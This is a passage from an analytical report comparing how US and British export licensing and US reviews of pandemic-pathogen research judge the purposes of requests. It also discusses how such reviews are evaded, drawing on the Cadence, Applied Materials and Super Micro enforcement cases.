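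The sample was small and far from random. CSIS sent the survey through three industry associations and received 31 substantive responses. The percentages are consistent with 27 answers to the question about review times, so the 56% would be just 15 companies. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees. CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Kate Koren, who co-wrote the survey, had left the Bureau of Industry and Security in January, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), so she knew the process firsthand but was not a detached observer.

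The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, ran a second survey in July 2026 and also got 31 respondents. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66% had licenses pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. Only 20 or 21 companies answered some of the questions. The council wants faster and looser licensing, and Zheng uses the results to argue that the delays cause American companies to lose sales to foreign competitors.

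The council's figures don't measure average waiting times. A company with 50 applications counts as delayed even if 49 of them went through in a month. A survey of pending cases also tends to pick out slow ones, since an application that takes 300 days is ten times as likely to be pending that day as one that takes 30.

The surveys and the official average can all be accurate. If nine applications in ten took 36 days and the tenth took 300, the average would be 62. The companies with slow applications would be the most likely to complain, and many of them would be selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. In the CSIS survey, the median review time was 210 days for companies that named China as a primary market and 135 for the others, although the groups had only 20 and 7 companies. Chinese cases were already slower than most before the recent delays, taking about 77 days in fiscal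 2022 against about 40 for all applications, according to the South China Morning Post.

### Why American licensing slowed down

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its licensing as expeditious. It points out that a review time of 62 days is well inside the limit and about the same as the 60 days in 2024, even though a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews at the end of 2025. It also presents greater caution as deliberate policy. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses involving companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chip maker SMIC. From April to December 2025, the bureau granted 16 such licenses, all for unusual situations such as winding down a business in a country under sanctions. A spokesperson quoted in Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025)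 said the bureau would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions.

Critics blame the bureau's leadership for the delays. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who has run the bureau since March 2025, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. His predecessors rarely intervened in individual cases. The article also reports that licensing officers were told early in 2025 to suspend all processing, which they did for months. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) reports that thousands of applications had stalled by that August, and that a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The bureau was also losing experienced staff.

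Current and former employees told NPR, in a story carried by WXXI News, that Kessler screened every application because he feared making a wrong decision. Koren thought the leadership no longer knew its goal, because the administration was trying to both restrict and promote technology sales to China. Kessler reportedly told his staff in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing. Someone familiar with the bureau's work told Bloomberg that closer political control had not caused a backlog, and that the bureau issued fewer decisions in 2025 partly because of the shutdown and partly because companies had filed 15% fewer applications than in 2024.

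Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made the critics' case in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that the bureau had processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2023, and compared the 62-day average with 38 days in 2023. The comparison of processing times is unfair to the current leadership, because most of the increase had happened by the end of 2024, before Kessler arrived.

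The larger gap in the bureau's defense is that it doesn't explain the backlog. A fall in applications can explain why officials made fewer decisions, but it should also have shortened the queue. The shutdown lasted 12% of the year and could account for some of the missing decisions, but it began long after the August reports of a backlog. The average processing time leaves out unfinished cases. If 1,000 applications had each been waiting 400 days and the bureau decided them all tomorrow, adding them to the 2025 figures would raise the average from 62 days to about 73. The average may therefore be higher in the year officials clear the old cases than in the year the backlog grew.

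Two of Bloomberg's sources said the number of processed licenses fell by roughly 25%. If this and the 15% fall in applications are both right, and officials kept pace with new applications in 2024, then the bureau received about 34,600 applications in 2025 and processed about 30,500, adding about 4,100 to the backlog. This estimate is rough and relies on anonymous sources, but the bureau could easily correct it by publishing how many applications it receives. Warren asked for that number, and CSIS recommended regular reports on processing times.

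Routine applications probably take a month or two, and a smaller number of sensitive ones much longer. Several companies told CSIS that their applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage until the bureau's leaders settled a policy. If so, much of the delay comes from waiting for that policy rather than from the difficulty of judging a purpose. Officials may already know who the buyer is and what it makes, but still have no instruction on whether to allow the sale.

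The caseload will probably grow. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added license requirements. One is an end-use control on advanced chips for any data center worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

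### Britain's figures

The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that the British licensing authority made 10,921 decisions in 2025 on standard individual licenses, which generally allow an exporter to send specified items to a specified recipient. It issued licenses in 95% of cases and refused them in 501, or 5%. In the first three months of 2026 it made 2,705 decisions, issuing licenses in 96% of cases and refusing them in 110, or 4%. These figures cover military as well as dual-use goods.

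The unit reports how many applications it finishes within a set time, which is more useful to an exporter than an average, which a few very long cases can raise. The unit is moving to a new computer system and counts time differently in the old and new systems, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

| | Finished within 20 working days | Finished within 60 working days |
|---|---|---|
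| Target | 70% | 99% |
| 2025, old system | 51% | 72% |
| 2025, new system | 53% | 91% |
| January–March 2026, old system | 55% | 78% |
| January–March 2026, new system | 66% | 92% |

In early 2026, the median British application took 16 days on the new system and 18 on the old one. The licensing unit was still missing its targets, which it blamed on increasingly complex dual-use cases, new sanctions and the change of systems. British licensing therefore also had trouble with dual-use cases, without the turmoil reported in Washington.

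When a catch-all clause applies to unlisted goods, British officials rate them "END" for suspected weapons of mass destruction or "MEND" for military end uses. The commentary does not give totals for these ratings, but the refusals allow a rough estimate for the military end-use clause. Britain refused an average of 304 standard licenses a year from 2008 to 2024, and at least 500 in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The unit says the main reason for the increase was the addition of China to the military end-use control in May 2022. Annual refusals have risen by about 200, so if "main" means more than half, that change accounts for over 100 refusals a year, or at least a fifth of the total. The estimate leaves out catch-all cases that officials approved.

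Both countries also reduce the number of individual reviews by approving some trade in advance. In 2025 Britain issued 247 open individual licenses, each covering multiple shipments, usually without a limit on quantity. The American equivalent for some high-technology goods is the Validated End-User program, in which officials examine a foreign company once and then let exporters ship specified items to it without individual licenses. In fiscal 2023, exporters sent 411 shipments to approved companies in China and India under the program. The bureau revoked the Chinese authorizations in September 2025 because it considered them a loophole for chip-making equipment. Approving a user in advance saves a lot of work, but officials then have to watch for changes in the user and reconsider the approval if their own view of the user changes.

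### Inspections before and after a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Of these, 1,786 took place after shipment and only 54 before the licensing decision. In fiscal 2023, 54 of 1,509 checks took place before the decision. An official visited a recipient before the decision about once for every 565 applications in 2025 and once for every 700 in 2023.

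A shortage of officers probably limits the number of checks. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, and two years earlier they worked from just seven cities. The time limit is not the obstacle, because it can be paused for an inspection.

Officials can also learn about a recipient without visiting it. The bureau's Information Triage Unit gathers what the government knows about foreign companies named in applications. It provided information on 629 applications in fiscal 2023, about one in 60. Other agencies may know more about some of the other recipients, but in many cases the officer probably has little beyond the application, the supporting papers and the results of an internet search.

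A check after shipment can stop only later shipments. In fiscal 2023, a quarter of all checks led to follow-up, such as a license denial, an investigation, or a listing on the Entity List or the Unverified List. That figure includes cases in which officials could not carry out the check or confirm that the recipient was genuine, so it is not the share of goods that recipients diverted. Officials also presumably choose to inspect recipients they already doubt, so the rate among all recipients should be lower. However, an inspector can visit a dishonest recipient and find nothing wrong.

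### Four virus projects

Reviews of research at the highest level are far rarer. The federal health department's group for enhanced pandemic pathogens, set up under the 2017 framework, has reviewed four projects. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* describes all four.

Two of the projects concerned the spread of bird flu viruses between mammals. Scientific reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had approved both in 2013, but the funding pause of October 2014 applied to them, and the money went to other research within the same grants. The institutes referred them to the group in 2018. The group found no safer method that would answer the same questions equally well, and it accepted both with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The funds became available in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. Most of that time passed before the group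 received the projects, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast it worked.

The other two arrived in 2019 and 2024, and the group rejected the enhancement work in both as proposed. The 2019 project belonged to a network of flu research centers, and the institutes funded the parts that did not involve enhancement. The 2024 project was mainly enhancement work and received no funding.

The group therefore refused the dangerous part of the work in two of its four cases, while American export officials deny one application in fifty. Four cases are far too few to establish a refusal rate, and they had been screened much more closely before they reached the group. A scientist had to propose the work, scientific reviewers had to consider it worth funding, and officials had to decide that it involved an enhanced pandemic pathogen as defined by the policy. The dispute over the Wuhan experiments was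 about whether officials should have decided that a project met that definition. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had sent 18 letters about projects it thought the 2014 pause covered, but only two projects from that period reached the group. Some of the others may have ended, changed or turned out not to qualify.

The four projects also don't measure how much dual-use research takes place. Universities and funding agencies handled ordinary dual-use research of concern under separate policies, and a project could go through that process without being reviewed by the health department's group. A group with one case every two years can study each in great depth, but it gets little practice and sets few precedents for others to follow. The group's replacement should have much more to do under the 2026 policy, because every life scientist who applies for federal money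 must now answer the question about dangerous research.

### Cases that never reach an official

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not review most exports individually. In fiscal 2023, American companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under its licenses, or 0.4% of all US exports by value. Another 0.9% left under license exceptions, where the exporter decides whether the conditions apply. Other departments license some of the remainder, mainly weapons, but exporters themselves had concluded that nearly all of it needed no license.

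Exporters also drop sales that they expect officials to refuse. Applying is slow and expensive, so companies mostly do it when they expect to succeed, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A high approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how strict officials are. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024) reports that officials approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications between 2018 and 2023 even though these involved Chinese companies on the Entity List. Each company's entry showed exporters how officials would treat an application, so they had little reason to file a hopeless one.

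The rate also depends heavily on what is measured. Officials approved 67% of those applications but only 38% of their value, because the unsuccessful ones were worth much more on average. In fiscal 2022, they denied or returned about 30% of all applications involving China. The comparable worldwide figure for 2023 was 15%. The worldwide denial rate that year was only 2%, but it excludes returned applications.

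A system that works very well and one that hardly works could both produce the same 580 denials. Suppose 10,000 suspicious orders arrive in a year. In a well-run system, exporters might recognize and drop 9,420 of them and apply for licenses for the other 580, which officials then refuse. In a badly run system, all 10,000 suspicious buyers might describe themselves as ordinary industrial customers, and exporters might ship every order without applying. Officials would still refuse 580 applications, but from exporters who had honestly described a questionable customer. The annual report would show a 2% denial rate in both cases.

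The number of research projects referred for review is also hard to interpret. A low number could mean that scientists avoid dangerous experiments, that they redesign them before applying, or that they do them without recognizing the danger. The threat of review may even do most of its good before a committee meets, when a scientist chooses a weaker strain to avoid having to explain a stronger one, but nobody counts the experiments that scientists decide not to propose.

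Because so much depends on exporters' own judgment, the advice they get matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, up 4,755 from the year before and more than the number of license applications it processed in the calendar year. But 57% of the companies that answered the question in the US-China Business Council's survey complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers, and Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. An exporter who cannot get an answer may give up a harmless sale or ship something that needed a license, and neither mistake would appear in the denial rate.

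Officials could learn more by inspecting a random sample of exports for which nobody had sought a license. If they found almost no harmful uses, the low denial rate would be reassuring. The 2026 research policy's audits of negative attestations would provide a similar check in biology if the auditors examined the experiments as well as the forms.

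## The knowledge reviewers need

An inspector who visited a random sample of customers would still have to recognize a harmful use when looking at one. That takes three kinds of knowledge:

- *Technical knowledge* is about what the item or experiment can do.
- *Intelligence* is about who the user is, including who owns the company and what it has bought before. Some of it comes from spies, but a lot comes from company registers and shipping records.
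- *Contextual knowledge* is about whether the stated use makes sense for this user.

Noticing that the order for 400 servo motors was too large for a company that sells ten drones a year took simple arithmetic and a rough idea of how a small drone business works. An engineer could say whether the motors were accurate enough to steer a missile, and an intelligence officer might know who was behind the trading company, but neither fact would have shown that the order was too large. Contextual knowledge is often this ordinary, but it is hard to write down because nobody publishes a list of normal order sizes for every trade.

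| Knowledge | Main holders in export licensing | Main holders in research review |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The exporter, and engineers at the Commerce, Defense and Energy Departments | The investigator |
| Intelligence | The intelligence services, embassies and enforcement officers | Officials who run background checks, and the intelligence services if somebody asks them |
| Contextual | The exporter's sales staff, and licensing officers who have seen similar orders | Colleagues, the university's committee and the funder's scientific staff |

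### Who knows what about an export

The exporter usually knows the product best and has talked to the customer, but it also wants the sale. A licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security, often an engineer, knows less about any one product but sees applications from competing companies. If one buyer orders harmless parts from five suppliers and all five apply for licenses, the officer may be the only person who can see the whole purchase.

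The other departments add more specialized knowledge. The Defense Department can judge what a foreign army would gain from an item. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it can ask people who know what a bomb program needs to buy. The State Department knows the recipient country's politics and has diplomats there. The intelligence services know most about front companies and secret purchasing networks. Under the licensing rules, the Central Intelligence Agency sits on the interagency Operating Committee without a vote, so it can describe a buyer, but the departments decide on the sale.

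Getting all this knowledge to the same person is difficult. An engineer who could see that a pump is too powerful for its stated use may never read the intelligence report on the buyer, and the analyst who wrote the report may know nothing about pumps. Exporters can't see the intelligence. The government gives them only its conclusions, through "is informed" notices and the Entity List.

The Entity List is useful only if officials keep it current, since a company that has been caught can start again under another name. According to Senator Warren's letter of July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee, officials added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, but none after October 9, 2025, although a later question in the letter refers to four additions in 2026. Warren also cited reports that the bureau had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security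 risks. If those reports are right, exporters lacked relevant intelligence that the government had, and an exporter who checked every name against the list could have sold to one of those companies in good faith.

### When experienced staff leave

Warren's letter also says that the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, which also runs the census, the weather service and the patent office, so the share lost at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licensing, could be much higher or lower. Warren asked how many employees had left the bureau since January 20, 2025, and how many of those positions it had refilled, which suggests that she had no reliable figure for the bureau.

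A head count would be a poor measure of lost knowledge. Suppose a licensing team has two officers with 20 years of experience each and eight with five years each. If the two senior officers leave, the team loses a fifth of its people and half of its 80 years of experience. Newly hired engineers could replace much of the technical knowledge, and the intelligence reports would still be on file. The contextual knowledge would be the hardest to recover, because officers gain it by seeing many ordinary orders and a few strange ones.

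Warren also asked whether the interagency committees that settle disagreements were still meeting regularly. These meetings matter as much as the number of staff, because departments with excellent people can still make bad decisions if the engineers and intelligence analysts never discuss a case together.

### The investigator's advantage

In research, the investigator holds most of the technical knowledge. They designed the experiment, have probably done similar ones, and may be among a handful of people in the world who can predict the result. They also have an interest in calling the project harmless. Declaring that it might be dangerous can lead to months of review and possibly no grant, and declaring it harmless avoids both unless somebody objects. When the evidence is unclear, even an honest scientist with a grant at stake can easily settle on the convenient reading.

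Others in the process have similar interests. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that American policies create real or apparent conflicts of interest by leaving critical decisions to researchers, their institutions and the agencies that fund them. The university benefits from the grant, and the agency has already decided that the science is worth supporting. Gillum and colleagues cite earlier research finding that investigators with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. A university committee probably also finds these investigators the hardest to overrule.

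Reviewers of research know much less about who will use it than reviewers of exports know about who will use the goods. The Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) notes that researchers must pass a background check before they work with pathogens on the federal select agent list. The health department's review group also looked at whether an institution had followed safety rules in the past. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that the 2026 policy requires researchers to disclose key personnel, affiliations and foreign collaborators. But these checks all concern the people doing the research, not the readers who might misuse it.

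Reviewers can depend heavily on the investigator for information, as they did with a bat coronavirus grant that paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. GAO reports that NIH officials placed the proposal outside the 2017 framework partly because nobody had shown that the newly found bat viruses could infect humans. The grantee's second-year progress report then described hybrid viruses built in the laboratory. NIH staff saw a risk and added a condition to the next year's grant, requiring the work to stop if the altered viruses grew by more than a set amount. This was a sensible response, but NIH had learned of the hybrid viruses from the grantee and would also depend on the grantee to report any growth past the limit.

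### "Reasonably anticipated"

The 2017 framework required funding agencies to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The health department's review group could consider only what the agencies referred, so what it reviewed depended on how they interpreted "reasonably anticipated." GAO found in January 2023 that the framework had no standard for the phrase, so agencies could interpret it inconsistently. The framework pointed readers to examples in an earlier report by the biosecurity board, but these mostly repeated the definition.

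One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. If a proposed experiment had a 60% chance of producing one, an official who used the first reading would refer it and an official who used the second would not. They could disagree this way even if they agreed completely about the biology, so more technical knowledge would not settle the disagreement.

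Officials disagreed about whether the criteria needed to be clearer. Those at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted that the wording was subjective and that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate. But the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had made every referral, had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the criteria were less clear than NIH claimed.

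GAO recommended that the department write a standard, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. The recommendation was still open in December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). GAO may not have counted the definition in the 2024 policy because that policy never took effect.

### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a laboratory-made coronavirus that combined material from two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. News reports presented the work as alarming, and officials at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said they had learned of it from the press. The grant applications and progress reports had not made clear that the group planned such experiments. NIH began examining whether the work should have gone through federal review.

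The university replied that it had met all its obligations. Its own biosafety committee and Boston's public health agency had approved the research. It said it had no duty to tell the institute because it had paid for the experiments itself, and federal money had only helped develop the tools. It also said the virus had not gained any function, because it was less dangerous than the original strain. Critics compared the virus with the milder strain then circulating, and it appeared more dangerous than that strain.

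The two sides therefore disagreed about what counts as federal funding and which strain to use for comparison. Neither question is about how to handle viruses safely, and a committee with excellent biologists could answer either one wrongly. A standard for "reasonably anticipated" could have set how likely an enhancement must be, but reviewers would still have needed to know which strain to compare against.

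According to GAO, the select agent program did not apply to the Boston virus. The program's list included hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the 2003 SARS virus, but the Boston virus contained no material from the 2003 virus. CDC had added those hybrids in November 2021, after an official at a research institution voluntarily told the program about planned work. CDC had kept the COVID-19 virus itself off the list because listing it would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic.

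### Whether reviewers agree

The obvious way to measure consistency is to give several committees the same proposals and compare their answers, but nobody seems to have published such a test for dual-use research. The closest thing is the biosecurity board's 12-to-6 split over a bird flu paper, which involved only one paper and an unusually expert panel.

The other evidence is indirect. At Gillum and colleagues' workshop on the 2024 policy, one participant pointed out that university scientists change which hosts or tissues common laboratory organisms can infect "all the time", so a literal reading of the policy would cover a huge amount of routine work. Another suggested replacing words like "potentially" with the graded confidence levels that intelligence analysts use, such as high, medium and low. These complaints were informed, but they came from people who had not yet had to apply the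 policy. They are good evidence that its text was unclear and weaker evidence of how often committees would disagree.

Experts also differ on how much good the research does, which matters when reviewers weigh benefits against risks. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, four said that gain-of-function research of concern had helped lead to vaccines and treatments for particular viruses, and four disagreed. GAO chose them to represent a range of views, so the split doesn't show that scientists in general are evenly divided, but a funder could assemble two well-qualified panels and get opposite answers.

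Anyone who ran a proper test would have to be careful with the statistics, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose two committees each review the same 1,000 projects and each flags 20, but only 10 projects are on both lists. They disagree about 20 projects and agree about 980, so their rate of agreement is 98%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if each committee flagged 2% of projects at random:

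$$p_e=0.02^2+0.98^2\approx 0.961,\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.98-0.961}{1-0.961}\approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these committees are about halfway between. The 98% agreement rate makes them look more consistent than they are, because they would still agree 96% of the time if their lists of dangerous projects had nothing in common. For half of the projects that one committee considers dangerous, a scientist could have had the work cleared at the other university.

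Since June 2025, NIH has expected universities with funding for genetic engineering research to publish the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings. A researcher could now use these minutes to compare different universities' decisions on similar experiments. The comparison would be imperfect evidence about dual-use review, because these committees mainly deal with laboratory safety, although at some universities the same people also review dual-use research.

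### GAO's five elements

GAO judged the 2017 framework against five elements of effective oversight, which it had developed for fields where accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, such as nuclear safety.

- *Ability to perform reviews* means that the overseer can carry out reviews and has the working knowledge to check compliance. The framework fell short because the department could not be sure that agencies were referring every relevant project.
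- *Transparency* means giving key information to the people most affected. The framework fell short here as well, because the department did not publish who was on the review group or how it applied its criteria.
- *Technical expertise* means having enough staff who can make sound safety and security assessments. GAO could not judge this because the department kept the group's membership confidential.
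- *Independence* means that the overseer is structurally separate from those it oversees. GAO identified no shortcoming, which seems generous, since the officials who decided what to refer worked for the institute that was considering funding the research.
- *Enforcement authority* means that the overseer can make people comply. The group could only make recommendations, but the funder's conditions on the two projects it supported after review were consistent with them.

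Officials said the department kept the members' names private because staff had received threats from people who believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. GAO proposed publishing the members' qualifications without their names, so that outsiders could see whether the group included, say, a specialist in laboratory accidents.

None of the five elements requires the overseer to know who the user is. This makes sense for a nuclear power station, where the main worry is an accident at a known site. But it is a large gap when reviewers have to judge purpose, because a review body could satisfy all five elements and still approve a request from a front company.

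In its 2026 report, GAO looked more broadly at how the health department's agencies review pathogen research. NIH's outside reviewers look for biological hazards and consider whether the safety plan is adequate, and staff then go through a checklist. For research in the government's own laboratories, committees at CDC and NIH also discuss the work with the scientists. GAO found these procedures generally consistent with federal biosafety guidance. It relied on documents and interviews with officials, so the finding is reassuring about the design of the reviews but is little evidence of how well reviewers carry them out.

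Outsiders still could not check the results. NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving any of the 15 agents and toxins named in the older dual-use policies. Its parent department told the White House, but not the public, what risks it had found and what precautions were taken. Officials at CDC and ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, told GAO they would support publishing general figures, including how many projects agencies had turned down because of risk. The Food and Drug Administration said it had turned down no projects for that reason and did not publish such information because no rule required it to.

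### Local and central review

The case for local review is that people near the work know its context best. A university committee knows whether a laboratory is careful and whether an experiment fits with what the group usually does. It can ask the researchers in person and notice a change in the work long before the next progress report reaches federal officials.

The discovery of an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, is an extreme example of how local knowledge can help. Snyder and colleagues describe how, in December 2022, a code enforcement officer followed up a complaint about cars parked at a supposedly empty warehouse and found nearly a thousand mice and samples of about 20 infectious agents. The company seemed mainly to be packaging fraudulent medical test kits. The officer didn't need training in virology to see that something was wrong, because she knew the building was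 supposed to be empty.

What happened next supports the case for central review. City officials could not assess the samples, and fourteen local, state and federal agencies became involved without a clear idea of who was responsible for what. A federal team tested nothing and concluded from the container labels that there were no select agents, although many labels were missing or illegible. The CDC then decided it had no authority to help with testing or cleanup. Local officials knew the context, but the federal government had the technical knowledge and used very little of it.

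Central reviewers also have less at stake in the investigator's career and the university's budget. They can receive intelligence that the government would not send to hundreds of campuses. They see more of the difficult cases, so they can treat similar projects alike and learn from earlier mistakes. Snyder and colleagues go furthest, proposing an independent federal authority that neither funds nor promotes research, modeled on aviation and nuclear power regulators. They point out that Canada, Switzerland and Britain have more unified systems and publish more life-science papers per person than the United States. This is fair evidence that such systems don't drive science away, but many other things affect how much a country publishes.

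The 2026 policy combines the two levels. Universities make the first assessment, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that they must train their researchers every year. The federal panel then conducts what NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* (2026) calls "independent, top-down assessments" of potentially dangerous projects. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant quoted by Infection Control Today, asked what specific gap another committee fills and who chooses its members. The panel's independence and access to intelligence reasonably answer the first question. But it still relies on others to refer the right cases, the weakness GAO found in the 2017 framework.

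Snyder and colleagues would divide the work differently. A central panel would review all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Institutions would review ordinary dual-use research and send their results to the authority, which could comment on a decision but overrule it only in extreme circumstances. This would reserve the scarcest experts for the rarest and most dangerous projects. It would also let one office compare how universities treat similar experiments and find the inconsistency that practitioners complain about but cannot now measure.

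They would also set up an advice office, separate from the regulators, and legally protect scientists who follow its advice. A scientist with a doubtful project could then ask for help before signing anything, with less fear that asking would start an investigation. This is probably the easiest way to get technical knowledge from the scientist, who has most of it.

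## How reviews of purpose are evaded or bypassed

Expert panels and advice offices help when people are willing to describe their real plans. Others lie to the reviewer, use an intermediary to hide their involvement, or arrange their work so that it never comes up for review. Reviews of purpose fail in five main ways.

| Failure | How the request gets through | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
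| False statement of use | Somebody gives a harmless purpose or recipient | A visit, or an engineer who sees that the item does not suit the purpose |
| Front company or middleman | The name on the order is not the real user's | Shared addresses, staff or owners |
| Deliberate ignorance | The supplier avoids learning facts that would oblige it to stop | Internal messages, once an investigation has begun |
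| Division into parts | Each piece looks harmless or falls below a threshold | Records that connect the pieces |
| Movement outside the rule's reach | The work happens in a place or a form, or with money, that the rule does not cover | Often nothing, because nobody has to report it |

One scheme can combine several of these methods. Lying on an export form is an offense, but moving activity outside a rule's scope can be legal.

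### Cadence and its customer's other name

Cadence Design Systems, of San Jose, California, makes software and hardware for designing chips. One of its customers was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is under the Central Military Commission. In February 2015, American officials put NUDT on the Entity List because it had used American components in supercomputers that the officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

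Cadence kept selling to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) through a customer account named Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports that the company admitted 56 violations between September 2015 and September 2020, involving exports worth $45.3 million. Cadence eventually froze the CSCC account because of its link to NUDT, but then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a company also linked to NUDT, which led to two more violations.

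The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes what employees knew. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would now need licenses. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees of the Chinese subsidiary installed equipment on NUDT's campus. In 2019, one of them had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the Chinese army.

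The company therefore had all the knowledge it needed for a correct decision, but different people held it. The compliance staff knew the rule. Sales staff in China, who earned commissions on their sales, knew the customer and hid the connection from the compliance staff. A review that relies on the exporter's knowledge can fail in this way even if the exporter's compliance office is honest.

Cadence did not report itself, and neither agency's announcement explains how investigators found out. Much of the published evidence consists of internal messages, which a licensing officer would not normally see. Cadence agreed to pay $95 million in civil penalties and nearly $118 million in criminal ones. Each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other, which left a total of just over $140 million, about three times the value of the exports. (The Justice Department counts at least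 59 exports up to September 2020, so the two agencies may be counting transactions differently.)

### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials made ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, was a large customer. On September 25, 2020, Applied Materials received an "is informed" notice that exporting the machines to SMIC required a license because of the risk of diversion to military use. SMIC was added to the Entity List that December.

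Applied Materials had been preparing for such a restriction since the spring. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the resulting "dual-build" process, which the company used only for SMIC. Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine, then sent it to a subsidiary in South Korea with the parts needed to finish it. The subsidiary completed and tested the equipment and shipped it to China. Some modules were only stored in Korea and left unchanged. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company sent equipment for 54 machines this way without a license. Including two other attempted shipments, the total value was about $126 million.

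Applied Materials' trade staff decided that the finished machines were foreign products, outside the American rules, because the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" them. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block when a shipment passed a checklist based on the test. The bureau does not accuse the company of hiding its customer.

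Sources differ on whether the company meant to evade the rules. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to a misunderstanding of the regulations, and the bureau's order also uses the word "misunderstanding". A law firm's note, Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), describes the case as "active evasion". The day after the notice arrived, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea, which supports the law firm's view. But staff can sincerely believe a bad legal theory, especially if it permits a sale they want. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, which is weak evidence that they could not show criminal intent.

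The company nevertheless paid the maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the shipments. It must also carry out two audits and could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to pay or to complete them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

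The order does not explain how the shipments were discovered. Reuters reported a criminal investigation in 2023, after the last violation (Freifeld and Ward, 2026, *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China*).

Officials had named the customer and explained their concern, and the company knew exactly where the machines were going, so nobody in this case had to discover a hidden purpose. The company was mistaken about whether the rule covered the machines. The bureau rejected the idea that dividing production between two countries changed whether the rule applied. It looked at the whole order, which had one buyer from the start, rather than at where workers had attached each part.

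### The Super Micro indictment

The allegations about servers from Super Micro Computer, another Californian company, involve much larger sums. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export the servers illegally to China. Converge Digest identifies them as a co-founder who sat on the company's board, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that the servers contained advanced Nvidia chips. The indictment does not establish guilt.

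The orders named a company in Southeast Asia as the customer. The indictment, as reported by Fox News, alleges that the co-founder and the manager directed that company's executives to place the orders, purportedly for its own use, while working with brokers and customers in China. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report for Reuters that the servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to other countries in the region. Prosecutors say the servers then went to China with false documents that concealed the end users.

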